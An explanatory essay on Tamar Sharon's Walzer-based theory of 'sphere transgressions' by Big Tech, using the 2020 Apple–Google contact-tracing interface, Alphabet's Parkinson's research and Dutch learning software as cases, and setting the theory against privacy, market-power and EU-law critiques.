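# Tamar Sharon's theory of "sphere transgressions" by Big Tech

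## Walzer's theory of separate spheres and why Sharon turned to it

Tamar Sharon, professor of philosophy, digitalization and society at Radboud University in Nijmegen, uses the term "sphere transgression" to describe how large technology firms turn an advantage in one area of life into power over others. She argues that companies such as Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft won their advantage in digital products and expertise more or less fairly, but now use it to gain unearned power over health, education, science and politics. She takes her standard for what counts as unearned from *Spheres of Justice* (1983), by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer.

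Walzer's theory is about distributive justice, which concerns who should get what and why. The best-known theory when he wrote was John Rawls's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what rules people would agree on if none of them knew their own talents, wealth or social position. Walzer thought this approach was so abstract that it neglected the goods people were dividing up. In *Walzer and Justice*, Reiner (2025) says the most distinctive feature of Walzer's theory is that it has no single set of principles for all goods. Walzer held that different goods should go to different people for different reasons.

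### Goods, meanings and principles

Walzer uses "goods" broadly, to include money, medical care, education and political office as well as love, honour and divine grace. He argues that people create goods together and, in doing so, give them meanings that the members of a society share. One of his examples is bread, which can be food, the body of Christ, the symbol of the Sabbath or a way of welcoming a guest. If its religious use ever clashed with its use as food, nobody could say in advance which should take priority. On Walzer's account, what a good means to the people who value it determines who ought to have it and why.

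A sphere is an area of social life organised around one such good, or a cluster of them, with its own principle for distributing them. *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) sets out the cases that matter most for Sharon's argument. Medical care should be distributed according to need, commodities through free exchange, and offices, meaning jobs and posts of responsibility, on merit. In politics the principles are equal citizenship and the capacity to persuade, so everyone has a vote and power goes to those who can convince the voters. A principle that is right in one sphere can be absurd in another. For example, love and affection are good reasons for marrying someone, but giving someone a public post for those reasons is nepotism.

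Medical care shows how Walzer's argument is supposed to move, indirectly, from the meaning of a good to a principle for distributing it. Walzer argued in the 1980s that American society ought to provide care according to need, although American voters kept electing a government that had promised to cut welfare spending. As Reiner reconstructs the argument, Walzer relied on a commitment that lies deeper than opinions about health insurance. Modern people care about long life and the avoidance of pain in a way that earlier societies did not, because those societies had less chance of reaching old age and a firmer belief in an afterlife. Given that commitment, a country that sells care to those who can pay is failing by its own standards. To refute this, an opponent has to show that the commitment to longevity doesn't exist or that it is compatible with a market in medicine; an opinion poll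 is not enough. Ronald Dworkin objected that social meanings are not shared, while Walzer, replying in The New York Review of Books, insisted that we cannot distribute goods until we understand what they mean to the people concerned.

### When inequality becomes unjust

Walzer's theory allows unequal shares. Some people may receive more medical care than others because they are sicker, grow rich through trade, or hold more political power because they are persuasive. In his view, injustice begins when a good from one sphere brings advantages in others, as when money buys political influence, family ties decide who gets a good education, or a minister jumps the queue for an operation. Walzer calls a good "dominant" when its holders, simply because they hold it, can "command a wide range of other goods".

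Walzer's general rule is that nobody should receive some good x merely because they hold some other good y, without regard to what x means. Wicks, Werhane and colleagues (2020), in *Spheres of Influence*, treat this as a test that people can apply to any society, because it assumes no particular list of goods and leaves in place the meanings each society gives its own goods.

The word "merely" means that the rule does not ban every use of a good from one sphere in another. A rich woman with pneumonia should get treatment because she is ill. A medical degree comes from the sphere of education, but it properly counts towards a hospital post because the work requires what the degree certifies. The rule excludes a y that is irrelevant to x or that is given more weight than its relevance warrants. Anyone who applies it to a technology company in a hospital therefore has to work out what the company's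 skill is relevant to and where that relevance stops.

A society that followed this rule would have what Walzer calls complex equality. People would be unequal within each sphere, but their standing in one would not determine their standing in the others. He hoped for a world with "no more bowing and scraping", so his idea of equality is more about how people relate to each other than about whether they own the same amount. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, goes further and reads complex equality as a theory of freedom, in which every citizen is equally free from domination and tyranny. That reading fits Sharon's use of the theory, since she is concerned more with power than with how much each person has.

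Walzer makes the empirical assumption that the same people are unlikely to come out on top in every sphere for the right reasons. If they did, blocking the conversion of one good into another would still leave a hierarchy. He bases this assumption on the variety of human talents: physical strength, memory, artistic gifts and the ability to express compassion do not usually occur together in one person. He calls it a "democratic wager", and he concedes that in a capitalist society goods convert into one another in "subtle and indirect" ways along lines of class, ethnicity and race.

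### Monopoly and dominance

Egalitarians commonly complain that a few people have too much of something. Walzer would call this a complaint about monopoly, in which one group holds a good and keeps it from everyone else. Dominance concerns what else the good can get for its holder. If money bought only commodities, a small class that owned nearly all of it would have bigger houses and more sailboats than their neighbours, but no better doctors and no special access to ministers. Money would be monopolised but not dominant. It would become dominant if it also bought school places and legislators, even if people held fairly similar amounts.

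The obvious remedy for monopoly is to share the good out evenly, which Walzer calls simple equality. Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, describes the people Walzer has in mind as wanting to make everyone as equal as possible in their overall situation. Suppose a state did give every citizen the same sum of money. Some would save it, others would spend it or start businesses, and the sums would soon differ again. Arneson, in *Against "Complex Equality"* (1990), sees a resemblance to an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which basketball fans each freely pay a little to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up rich, and the original distribution survives only if somebody keeps interfering. Walzer worries that a state strong enough to keep money equal would have to intervene constantly, and that political power would then become the good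 everyone had reason to seize.

This is why he thinks dominance is the deeper problem. Breaking a monopoly changes who holds the dominant good, but its holders can still use it to get everything else, so the contest for it starts again. Weakening its dominance makes the remaining inequality matter less. Wicks and colleagues add that dominance encourages monopoly, which makes sense because people have the most reason to hoard a good that can get them all the others.

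### Tyranny and blocked exchanges

Walzer calls disregard for the boundaries between spheres tyranny. He takes the term from the seventeenth-century French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who wrote in his *Pensées* that there are different orders of merit and that the desire to dominate regardless of those differences is tyrannical. In Pascal's examples, strength may earn fear and learning may earn belief, but a strong man who demands love because he is strong is being tyrannical. Tyranny in this sense can be quite small, but its worst form, which Sharon (2021) emphasises in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, is the accumulation of advantage across all spheres, so that the same people dominate in every one.

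The source of tyranny can also change over time. Walzer saw the history of liberalism as one of building walls between spheres, above all to limit government. By the 1980s he thought liberals had become less alert to the market, and in a 1984 essay he warned that wealth, once political tyranny is gone, "itself takes on tyrannical forms". Sharon concludes that people have to keep redrawing the lines between spheres as new kinds of advantage appear.

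Walzer's main defence against money is the blocked exchange, a trade that law or custom forbids even when both parties want it. For example, a citizen may not sell her vote to a neighbour. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's blog summary of Walzer's chapter on money, lists other things that may not be sold, including human beings, officials' decisions, criminal justice and exemptions from military service or jury duty. Blocked exchanges reduce money's dominance by limiting what it can buy, but they leave monopoly alone because they take no money from anyone. In *Money and commodities*, Walzer likewise asks what money can buy before he considers how much each person should have, because its distribution matters more when it can buy more things.

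### From the "Googlization of health" to Walzer

Sharon most likely coined the phrase "sphere transgression" for an idea that was Walzer's. Stevens and colleagues attribute the phrase to Walzer, but they give no page for it, though they give one for his definition of a dominant good. Their article's contribution statement credits Sharon with conceiving the idea. Walzer's opening chapter has sections on dominance and monopoly and on tyranny, but none with "transgression" in its title.

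Sharon's starting point, before she turned to Walzer, was what she called the "Googlization of health research" in a 2016 article. Consumer technology companies were entering medicine with products such as ResearchKit, Apple's software for running clinical studies through the iPhone. Many critics saw this as the market invading medicine. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer called this way of thinking the "hostile worlds" doctrine, which holds that market and non-market life are separate and that contact between them corrupts non-market life.

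Sharon came to think that this picture included too few worlds, because people who defended the partnerships seldom appealed to market values. Apple's executives talked about democratizing medical data. Verily, Alphabet's life-sciences company, talked about managing a flood of information. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said that the company made no money on ResearchKit and had built it because it would be good for society. Sharon grants that such statements do not reveal anyone's real motives, but she found the same reasoning among doctors and university scientists. The study protocol of the Personalized Parkinson Project, which Verily runs with Radboud's medical centre, cites Verily's analytics as a way of tackling questions of "great scientific and clinical value". Scientists have an interest in defending projects they are partners in, but their statements are still evidence that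 something other than money was giving the companies access to medicine.

She sorted these defences using the "orders of worth" described by the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. These are vocabularies that people use to justify themselves in a dispute, each with its own idea of the common good. The civic order, for instance, prizes equality and solidarity, while the industrial order prizes efficiency and professional competence. Boltanski and Thévenot began with six orders and later work added two; Sharon proposed another, organised around health. The method is good at recording which values people invoke, but it cannot judge between them because it treats every order as equally worthy. A researcher could use it to establish that a hospital manager had praised a company's efficiency, but not to judge whether efficiency should have decided the matter.

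Sharon calls this gap a "normative deficit" and turned to Walzer to fill it. His theory lets her say that a reason can be good in one sphere and out of place in another. Boltanski and Thévenot's approach was already related to his, since they acknowledged *Spheres of Justice* as an inspiration and, like Walzer, drew on Pascal's remark about tyranny. Sharon named the combination a "normative pragmatics of justice". She used it to conclude that the most dangerous conversion now under way may be that of technical expertise, especially in data, into authority over medicine and politics, a conclusion the hostile-worlds critics had not reached. Her later work with Stevens and Kraaijeveld gave that expertise its own sphere, the sphere of the digital.

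Sharon published the core of the argument before she set out its theoretical basis in full. In *Blind-sided by privacy* (July 2020), she argued that Apple and Google's legitimate advantage in making digital goods had given them illegitimate access to health policy, through the system they built for Covid-19 contact-tracing apps.

Much of this work took place within Digital Good, a project that Sharon led and the European Research Council funded from 2019 to 2024. According to *Digital health research and collective welfare*, the project's description on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the team's task was to map the different conceptions of the common good held by people in partnerships between technology firms and public research institutions. This mapping is the part of the method that draws on Boltanski and Thévenot. The team then studied the Parkinson project, the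 contact-tracing system, medical researchers' use of ResearchKit and the involvement of companies such as Microsoft and Huawei in the European Commission's rules on health data. *The Digital Disruption of Health Research and the Common Good*, the final report on the same database, presents sphere transgressions as a framework the team developed in response to risks it found in these cases. The team also proposes using the framework well beyond medicine, in education, transport and the media, and even for digitalization that involves no large technology company.

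Sharon has since taken up that wider programme. In February 2026 iHub, her research centre at Radboud, announced new Dutch funding for her DigiPub project in *Prof. Tamar Sharon Awarded Prestigious NWO VICI Grant*. The project studies how public sectors can keep their autonomy and integrity as they come to depend on Big Tech's services and infrastructure.

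## How digital expertise becomes power over health, education, science and politics

Technology companies usually enter hospitals, schools and ministries because people there want what they sell. Sharon's argument concerns the power that the companies gain along with the contract. Its fullest version, by Stevens and colleagues, has five steps:

1. There is a sphere of the digital. Its goods are digital products and the expertise to make them, and its principle of distribution is a form of merit.
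2. The large technology firms won their advantage in this sphere largely by merit. They worked hard on hardware, software, cloud infrastructure and data analysis and became very good at them, so their lead is not unjust in itself.
3. As the rest of society digitalizes, other spheres come to want this good. Hospitals and schools that are short of staff look to software for help, and so do farmers trying to reduce environmental damage. Digital expertise becomes a dominant good.
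4. The firms that hold it gain entry to these spheres and influence over how they work. They do not necessarily have the domain expertise that should guide decisions there, and they are not accountable in the way that public bodies are.
5. An advantage that was legitimate in the sphere of the digital therefore becomes illegitimate when it turns into power over medicine, education or politics.

The second step looks generous to the companies. Stevens and colleagues concede in a note that manipulative data practices and takeovers of smaller competitors also contributed to the firms' success, but they rely on the claim that many people see that success as mainly earned. The conclusion holds even if those people are wrong, since a company that succeeded by cheating has even less claim to direct a hospital. The alleged wrong is using success in the digital sphere to gain power in other spheres.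 On this argument, even a firm that had beaten its rivals fairly and never misused anyone's data would have no right to decide how a country fights an epidemic.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which objects that tech companies lack both relevant expertise and accountability. A company can hire experts, and Sharon cites a 2018 Fortune report that Apple had hired nearly 50 doctors, but this does not make Apple answerable to patients or voters.

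Public bodies often invite technology companies into these fields. In March 2020 the White House asked Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon to join meetings of its Covid-19 task force, and British officials asked the same companies and the data-analysis firm Palantir for help. When Google promised 100,000 Wi-Fi hotspots for remote schooling in California, the state's governor said, "We need more Googles". At least in the United States and Britain, Sharon links this eagerness to decades of outsourcing and budget cuts that left governments less able to do the work themselves. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the people who ask for digital solutions deserve as much scrutiny as the companies that supply them.

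These invitations make it harder to call the companies' power illegitimate. An elected minister who hires a software company is using authority that voters gave her, and they can remove her if the contract goes badly. But that defence works only if she could have refused or changed the terms. In Sharon's main case, several governments found that they had little ability to do either.

### The contact-tracing interface of April 2020

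Contact tracing is an old method of fighting infectious disease. Health workers ask infected people whom they have been near, then find and advise those people. Covid-19 spread quickly, often through people without symptoms, and there were too few tracers, so governments hoped that smartphones could do part of the job.

Many European governments favoured Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects a phone to its headphones, because it can register that two phones were close together without recording where they were. Each phone broadcasts a random number and logs the numbers it receives from other phones. In Apple and Google's design, the number changes every 10 to 20 minutes. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the phones that were nearby can display a warning.

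The dispute was about where to store and match these logs. In a centralised system, such as Singapore's or Australia's, phones send their data to a database controlled by a health authority, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralised system, the logs stay on the phones, which do the matching. Privacy advocates feared that governments would find other uses for a central database and keep it after the pandemic. A group of European academics therefore designed a decentralised protocol called DP-3T.

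Some public health experts wanted central storage because a Bluetooth signal is poor evidence that anyone has been at risk. Some phones pick up signals from 30 metres away and cannot distinguish a sender at 1 metre from one at 29. The signal also passes through walls that would stop a virus, and it carries no information about ventilation. Officials who could see the data could try to remove meaningless contacts before sending warnings, so that people would not receive too many false alarms and stop paying attention. Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025) note in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* that central data would also have helped officials spot clusters of infection.

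Apple and Google announced their system during this argument. It was an application programming interface, a set of functions in the phone's software that other developers' apps can use. Governments would still supply the apps, but only decentralised apps could use the interface. The design closely followed DP-3T, and Marcel Salathé, who helped write that protocol, called it "a no-brainer" for his group. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, also welcomed it.

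France had been developing a centralised app and asked Apple and Google for a workaround. They refused, so France carried on alone, and the press portrayed it as caring less about privacy than the companies did. Latvia adopted the interface, but a representative of its government described the talks as running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Britain's National Health Service rejected the companies' plan in April 2020 in favour of a centralised app, which it later had to redesign.

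Germany is a less clear case. Kraaijeveld and Sharon list it with Norway and Britain among the countries that had to redesign centralised apps, but in 2020 Sharon had named it among those that chose decentralised storage after the debate that DP-3T set off. If the academics persuaded the German government, its change is weak evidence of corporate power. The French and Latvian complaints are better evidence, although they come from officials who had not got their way.

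In Sharon's account of this episode, Apple and Google converted digital expertise into influence over public health, where legitimacy should come mainly from epidemiological expertise, and over politics, where it should come mainly from democratic accountability. Walzer's rule that people should not be given one good merely because they hold another helps show how far the companies' skill could justify their role.

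Apple and Google's skill with phones was exactly what was needed to make iPhones and Android phones exchange numbers securely. It was also relevant to part of the choice between central and local storage, such as how easily someone could break into a central database, but not to how that danger should be weighed against missed outbreaks. Nor did it give the companies the authority to settle the choice for a whole country, which has to come from that country's citizens. They gained that power anyway, although their ownership of the two main mobile operating systems probably had as much to do with this as their skill.

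Sharon objects to Apple and Google deciding how contact-tracing data would be stored, whatever the merits of their choice. The choice itself can be defended. Privacy experts had recommended decentralised storage and the European Parliament had called for it, so the companies arguably enforced a policy that elected representatives already supported. But the same power would have let them insist on a worse design, and Latvian voters who disliked it could not have voted them out. Sharon does not ask for a complete separation of spheres, since tracing contacts by phone takes both technical and epidemiological expertise. She proposes that law, professional practice and oversight should set conditions that a company must meet before it enters a new sphere.

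### The four harms

Sharon names four harms that sphere transgressions can cause, none of which depends on a breach of privacy:

- companies crowd out domain expertise;
- the public comes to depend on companies for essential goods;
- private actors whom nobody elected shape public policy;
- the same companies gather decision-making power across several spheres.

Human contact tracers show what domain expertise involves. They judge which encounters matter, win the trust of the people they call and check whether someone has enough food for a 14-day quarantine. An app notification cannot do this. But most of this expertise is lost whenever contact tracing is automated, and France's centralised app would have been no better at these tasks than an app that used Apple and Google's interface. The companies themselves ruled out the central oversight that some epidemiologists wanted, which is a narrower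 loss than Sharon's description of the tracers' work suggests.

Kraaijeveld and Sharon explain dependence mainly through lock-in. A health service that adopts one product usually has to adopt the company's cloud, apps and operating system as well, because other suppliers' products will not work with it. During the pandemic, gifts also created dependence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Americans should "be a little more grateful" for what technology companies had done. Sharon replies that gratitude has no place in a social contract. Citizens can demand a public service as a right, but they have little say over a gift, which the giver can withdraw at will.

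The interface is her main evidence that unelected companies can shape policy. Her other examples are milder. In May 2020, for instance, Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, announced that Schmidt would chair a commission on how the state should use technology after the pandemic. Schmidt gained influence without being elected, but an elected governor appointed him, and New Yorkers could hold Cuomo responsible for that decision.

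Walzer calls the gathering of power across spheres tyranny, and it is visible only when several sectors are considered together. In 2020, Alphabet's subsidiary Verily ran a website that screened people for Covid-19 and directed them to testing sites, of which there were soon 130 in 12 American states. Verily then merged the service with Project Baseline, its existing programme for collecting health data from volunteers and connecting them with clinical studies. Sharon expected the screening tool to steer people towards enrolling in trials, which would have given the company an advantage in medical research as well as a role in public health.

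### Parkinson's research and Dutch classrooms

Alphabet's work on Parkinson's disease shows how a company can influence what scientists study. According to Kraaijeveld and Sharon, the company has developed hardware and software for this research over the past decade and provided more than $1 billion in funding. Sergey Brin, the former head of Alphabet, has said he took an interest in the disease because a rare form of it runs in his family. Kraaijeveld and Sharon accept that the research may benefit public health, but they object that a personal interest has helped set a research agenda.

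Their evidence that this harms other research is indirect. They cite the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who studied the Gates Foundation and argued that large donors can draw money and attention away from other needs, but they do not identify a disease that lost funding because Alphabet favoured Parkinson's. The case also involves the conversion of both money and digital expertise into influence over medical research. Walzer was already worried about the conversion of money, and a billion dollars would buy such influence even if it came from a mining company. Digital expertise comes in with the devices and data analysis that Verily offers its academic partners.

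In education, technology companies have moved from supplying software to influencing how teachers use it. Google gives the title "Google Reference School" to schools that it judges to have made outstanding use of its products, and it trains teachers to get the most out of them. Stevens and colleagues take this as a sign that these companies increasingly have a say in what and how pupils learn. The title doesn't oblige teachers to do anything, so its influence depends on whether parents and school boards treat it as a mark of good teaching. Stevens and colleagues offer no evidence on that.

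Kerssens and Van Dijck (2023), in *Transgressing local, national, global spheres*, traced one product through several layers of suppliers. In 2019, Malmberg, which has published Dutch school materials since 1886, launched Bingel, a learning application that adapts exercises to each pupil's progress. Start-ups were already selling similar software to Dutch schools, and Malmberg lacked the technical expertise to build its own quickly. Its Finnish parent company, Sanoma, had therefore signed a contract in 2014 with Knewton, a New York firm.

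Malmberg's developers arranged its lessons into what Knewton called a knowledge graph, which specifies the concepts each exercise teaches or tests. Knewton's software used this graph and pupils' answers to estimate what each child had mastered and recommend what to do next. Knewton relied on Amazon's cloud to process the data.

In the classroom, Bingel looked like a self-contained product from Malmberg, a publisher teachers knew. Schools knew almost nothing about how Knewton handled their pupils' data, and Malmberg could not properly explain the recommendations to them because Knewton kept the workings of its software confidential. Choosing what a child should practise next is part of a teacher's job, and Dutch schools were now getting advice on it from a system they could not inspect.

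Malmberg began to phase out Knewton in 2021, two years after the launch, and replaced it with technology that Sanoma had developed. So schools and publishers can sometimes leave such arrangements. The cloud is harder to leave. Kerssens and Van Dijck report that Amazon, Google or Microsoft supplies the computing capacity and storage for every educational web application in the Netherlands. But Amazon did not choose pupils' exercises, and Malmberg, which brought Knewton into the classroom, had more than a century of experience with schools. Bingel is therefore good evidence of dependence and lost oversight, but weaker evidence that Big Tech itself took over educational decisions.

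### Sphere Transgression Watch

To show how widespread such involvement had become, Sharon's team launched a public website, Sphere Transgression Watch, in April 2022. A timeline shows the companies' presence growing in each sphere, and visitors can open a sphere to find the newspaper articles, blogs and company web pages behind the entries. Radboud University's launch notice, *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies*, lists nine firms: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Palantir, IBM, Meta, Alphabet and the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Stevens, Sharon and van Gastel count eight in *In/visibilities in Data Studies*. Neither source gives the number of entries in the archive.

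The team gathered the material itself because no public register of such initiatives existed. Outsiders can propose entries through a form, and the site's *About us* page credits three people with substantial contributions. The team says on its *Contact us* page that it mainly researches health and medicine. A sphere may therefore have many entries because the contributors know it well, and a rising line may partly reflect growing press interest in Big Tech.

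Even a complete archive would not show how much injustice there was. It would count both a hospital's purchase of cloud storage and the contact-tracing interface as entries into health, although only the interface set terms for national policy. Applying Walzer's rule requires knowing whether a company's skill was relevant to the influence it gained, which product announcements seldom reveal. iHub itself says on its *Sphere Transgression Watch* page that transgressions "may be beneficial".

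The website looks more alarming than its sources do. Stevens, Sharon and van Gastel explain that much of their material was very positive messages about new products, and they worried that a plain list would read as a celebration of Big Tech. They chose red, black and white to suggest risk and rejected more reassuring colours such as green and blue. The impression of danger comes partly from the designers' prior judgement, so it is not independent evidence for that judgement.

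Sharon has made more modest claims for the idea of a transgression when speaking in public. In an interview with Riemens in *Thinking beyond privacy*, she said that researchers still had to work out how to identify a transgression, and whether public sectors could work with Big Tech companies in "non-transgressive ways". In a talk summarised by the University of Amsterdam (2022), she described a transgression as a "red flag" that calls for deeper investigation.

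## Where the theory parts from privacy and market-power critiques

Most criticism of Big Tech is about what companies do with personal data or how they dominate markets and infrastructure. Sharon accepts that both are serious problems, but argues that people who look only for them will overlook cases like the contact-tracing interface, where two companies protected users' data and still set terms for national health policy.

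### Following the data or following the company

The privacy critique closest to Sharon's view also draws on Walzer. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that the philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, in 1997, and Helen Nissenbaum, in 2010, had already applied his theory to information. Both argued that information generated in one sphere, or "context" in Nissenbaum's terms, should not carry over into another. If a woman tells a contact-tracing app that she has Covid-19 and her employer uses that information to decide whether she may return to work, he wrongs her, even if the information is accurate and nobody hacked anything. Sharon mentions this among the uses of contact-tracing data that people feared in 2020. Privacy campaigners also had a precedent, since governments greatly expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 and never fully scaled it back.

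Sharon and her colleagues examine which sectors companies move into, whereas van den Hoven and Nissenbaum examine where data goes. The two approaches give different results in the contact-tracing case. The data stayed on people's phones, so a privacy theorist had no improper flow to object to. But Apple and Google had moved from making phones to deciding what kind of app a health ministry could use.

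Sharon also makes the stronger claim that privacy-friendly design can help a company enter a new sphere. Privacy experts endorsed the companies' system, which made it easier for governments to adopt, and a government that held out, as France did, had to explain why it wanted more of its citizens' data than Apple did. One privacy consultant called the companies "the most efficient privacy regulators in the world". He was describing how well they protected people, but regulating is normally a public authority's job.

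Apple's privacy rules also gave it leverage. MacRumors' *France Wants Apple to Lift iPhone Bluetooth Restrictions* (2020) explains that an iPhone app could not use Bluetooth in the background if it would move the data it collected off the phone. Apple designed this rule to protect users, and it made a centralised tracing app almost useless.

One episode cannot show how often this happens, and not every privacy expert was persuaded. The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman warned that building contact tracing into the operating system would create a dormant capacity for mass surveillance under the companies' control. A broad enough theory of privacy can therefore account for some of the power that worries Sharon. It is much less useful when nobody's data is at risk, as when Google trains teachers to use its products. Sharon's argument is strongest against treating privacy as the only test,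 and she does not suggest relaxing that test.

### Data as a commodity and platforms as infrastructure

Critics of market and platform power already look beyond privacy. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) and *The Platform Society*, by José van Dijck and her co-authors, are among the best-known examples. In Sharon's summary, these critics describe companies that profit from the data people produce while searching, chatting or tracking their health, and then use the platforms they own to make other organisations depend on them.

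*Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism* explains why platforms are so powerful. They are infrastructure through which other parties deal with each other, they become more valuable as more people use them, and their owners can give some services away while charging more for others. This last feature allows the market critique to explain apparent generosity. Tim Cook's remark that Apple makes no money on ResearchKit is consistent with the critique, because the software runs on iPhones, which Apple sells.

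These critics can also make arguments that aren't economic. In *Public Actors Without Public Values*, Taylor (2021) argues that people increasingly cannot opt out of dealing with technology companies, so the companies may have to meet the standards we set for public bodies. Her standard is non-domination, which leads to a conclusion close to Sharon's without requiring anyone to decide where medicine ends and politics begins.

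Stevens and colleagues reply that digitalization changes a sphere even when nobody sells the data. Electronic patient records, for instance, changed how hospitals organize care and what information doctors have to collect. This is true, but it makes the theory harder to apply. If a public hospital writes its own software and its doctors then spend their days filling in forms, medicine may well have suffered, but no outsider has converted an advantage into power over it. The complaint in that case is about software, and it is hard to see whom Walzer's rule would restrain.

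They also reply that hospitals and schools seek out technology companies for their know-how as well as their market position. This is the main point of disagreement, and it builds on an argument Sharon made in 2021.

### More than two worlds

That argument was against the "hostile worlds" view, which divides society into the market and everything else. People who hold this view usually grant the market two values, the freedom to trade and the general benefit of trade, and place most other moral values outside it. Neither value appeared much in the public statements Sharon collected from companies and their partners.

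Sumbul Desai, Apple's vice-president of health, said an electrocardiogram on a watch would help customers "engage" with their doctors differently. Sharon classes this as an appeal to political "voice", a say in one's own care, and contrasts it with the market freedom to take one's business elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, argued that solving problems such as disease and climate change would take an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and he did not expect it from human behaviour. A doctor praised Amazon for understanding that care for older people had to be innovative.

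In terms of Boltanski and Thévenot's orders of worth, Desai's words belong to the civic order, praise for a company's data analysis to the industrial order, and praise for disruption to the "project" order, which values experiment and activity over caution. In their account, even the market is a moral order, because traders have to set aside their own peculiarities to agree on what a good is worth.

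Sharon argues that public justifications can influence what companies build, even when the companies are only trying to look good. Doctors and scientists gave the same justifications, which shows what people find persuasive but doesn't show that expertise mattered more than money in any particular deal. Persuasion still matters when a company needs an invitation. A hospital board that would reject an openly commercial pitch may accept one about patient empowerment.

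Sharon thinks any of these orders could do damage if it dominated medicine. The civic order could make sharing medical data a moral duty, and by weakening paternalism, it could also weaken the habit of watching over vulnerable patients. What she calls the vitalist order, which puts health above everything, could justify constant monitoring. She fears the industrial order most, because expertise in data makes the companies "necessary passage points" in every sector that digitalizes. They may also come to be seen as medical experts and start choosing what to research.

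It is an open question whether expertise is a greater danger than money. Money reaches at least as far and can buy expertise. *A scoping review of ethical aspects of public-private partnerships in digital health* reports that large technology companies are recruiting staff from top public organisations, which leaves public healthcare more dependent on industry. A company that does this uses its wealth to acquire the domain expertise that Sharon says it lacks.

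### Expertise or control of the phone

Sharon presents the contact-tracing interface, her best case, as a conversion of technical expertise into influence over public health. But Apple and Google also control the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, so that influence may have come from market power too.

Under the iPhone's Bluetooth rule, France's contact-tracing app would work only while the phone was unlocked and the app was open. Such an app has to run all day in somebody's pocket, so the restriction was crippling. Cédric O, the French digital minister, asked Apple to lift it in time for a launch on 11 May 2020, and NDTV reported that France later accused the company of refusing to help. Timothy Sung says on a London School of Economics blog that many countries failed to build their own apps because outside developers could not get around such limits. Britain's app could not detect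 some iPhones, and the government abandoned it in June.

According to *Governing digital crisis responses*, Apple and Google removed the obstacle for apps that used their own system by moving the tracing protocol out of individual apps and into the operating system. They had taken much of the protocol from DP-3T, the academics' design, so knowing how to trace contacts privately did not set them apart.

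If Apple's best engineers had worked for the French government, they would have written a better app, but it would still have stopped working when the user locked the phone. Control of the operating systems therefore explains why the companies could dictate terms. Expertise explains less, mainly how quickly they got two rival systems to work together. *Sovereignty in the Digital and Contact Tracing Apps* calls this kind of control "hardware and software sovereignty" and quotes the anti-monopoly campaigner Matt Stoller, who called the companies "a private government".

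Sharon noted in her 2020 article that governments' contact-tracing apps risked failure without the cooperation of Apple and Google, which own the two main mobile operating systems. Her theory can account for this dependence, since the goods of the digital sphere include products as well as expertise, and an operating system is a product. But this explanation is much the same as the one critics of platform power already give. It also weakens the claim that the companies earned their advantage on merit. Good engineering may explain why people buy iPhones, but governments could not get around the two companies more because there were so few alternatives.

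The two explanations also call for different remedies. If expertise was decisive, governments should hire engineers and have them work alongside epidemiologists. That would not have helped France, which needed a legal power to make Apple open up a phone function. The European Union created something like that power in 2022 when it adopted the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", to let other providers use the same operating-system features that the platforms use themselves, subject to security safeguards. This remedy comes from the market-power tradition, which Sharon considers too narrow.

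Her theory better explains why the companies' power would be a problem even if they used it well. An essay published by SCL, the British Society for Computers and Law, argues that the British government changed course largely because Apple refused to give in, and that ministers would almost certainly have launched the more intrusive app if it had worked. The essay concludes that Big Tech's dominance benefited British citizens in this case. If that is right, an unelected company protected people from their elected government after privacy experts had failed to persuade ministers.

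The same essay explains why citizens should not rely on such protection. Both companies had given in to Russian pressure to show Crimea as Russian territory in their map apps. They tend to follow the rules of authoritarian states, which can credibly threaten to shut them out, and to impose rules on democracies, which would find it very hard to ban the iPhone. Apple also uses privacy to sell phones, so in 2020 its interests happened to match those of British users. A court or data protection authority could also have blocked the app, but it would have had to answer to the public for doing so. Sharon's case depends on this difference in accountability, which may not matter to someone who cares only about the outcome.

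### What European law leaves out

The European Union has done more than most governments to restrain technology companies, so its laws are a good test of whether rules on privacy and competition are enough. Sharon and Raphaël Gellert argue that they are not. IViR's *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), which announced a lecture by Sharon on their article, names three risks that they think the EU's strategy fails to address properly:

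- the public sector gets too little in return for what it contributes;
- companies reshape sectors to suit their own interests;
- public services come to depend on companies for basic goods.

"Paying twice" is an example of the first. A health service spends public money on treating patients and keeping their records, lets a company use the records to train an AI model that the company owns, and then has to buy the product. Kraaijeveld and Sharon say that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) came close to this during the pandemic. The NHS gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir access to its data in exchange for analytics, and the original terms gave the companies property rights in the models they trained.

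The companies would also have contributed, and Kraaijeveld and Sharon concede that such products might not exist without them. They give no figure for any NHS payment to buy something back, so the case shows how a public service could pay twice but not whether this one did. The bargain can still be unfair even if the company removes every patient's name and fully complies with data protection law.

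Sharon and Gellert give three reasons for the gap in EU law on sphere transgressions. Its rules concentrate on data, which is not always at stake in a sphere transgression. They protect civil and political rights, while the greater danger may be to socio-economic rights, such as access to health care. They also aim to make markets fair, although health and education are not markets that need more competition. Sharon made a similar point in her 2022 interview with Riemens, saying that none of the EU's new laws "look at society as an aggregation of sectors".

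The argument about markets follows from Walzer's distinction between monopoly and dominance. Competition law can stop Google from being the only company that sells learning software to schools. If five companies sold it, a school could switch more easily and would depend less on any one of them. But all five might design their products around what is easy to measure, and teachers would have no more influence over the design than before.

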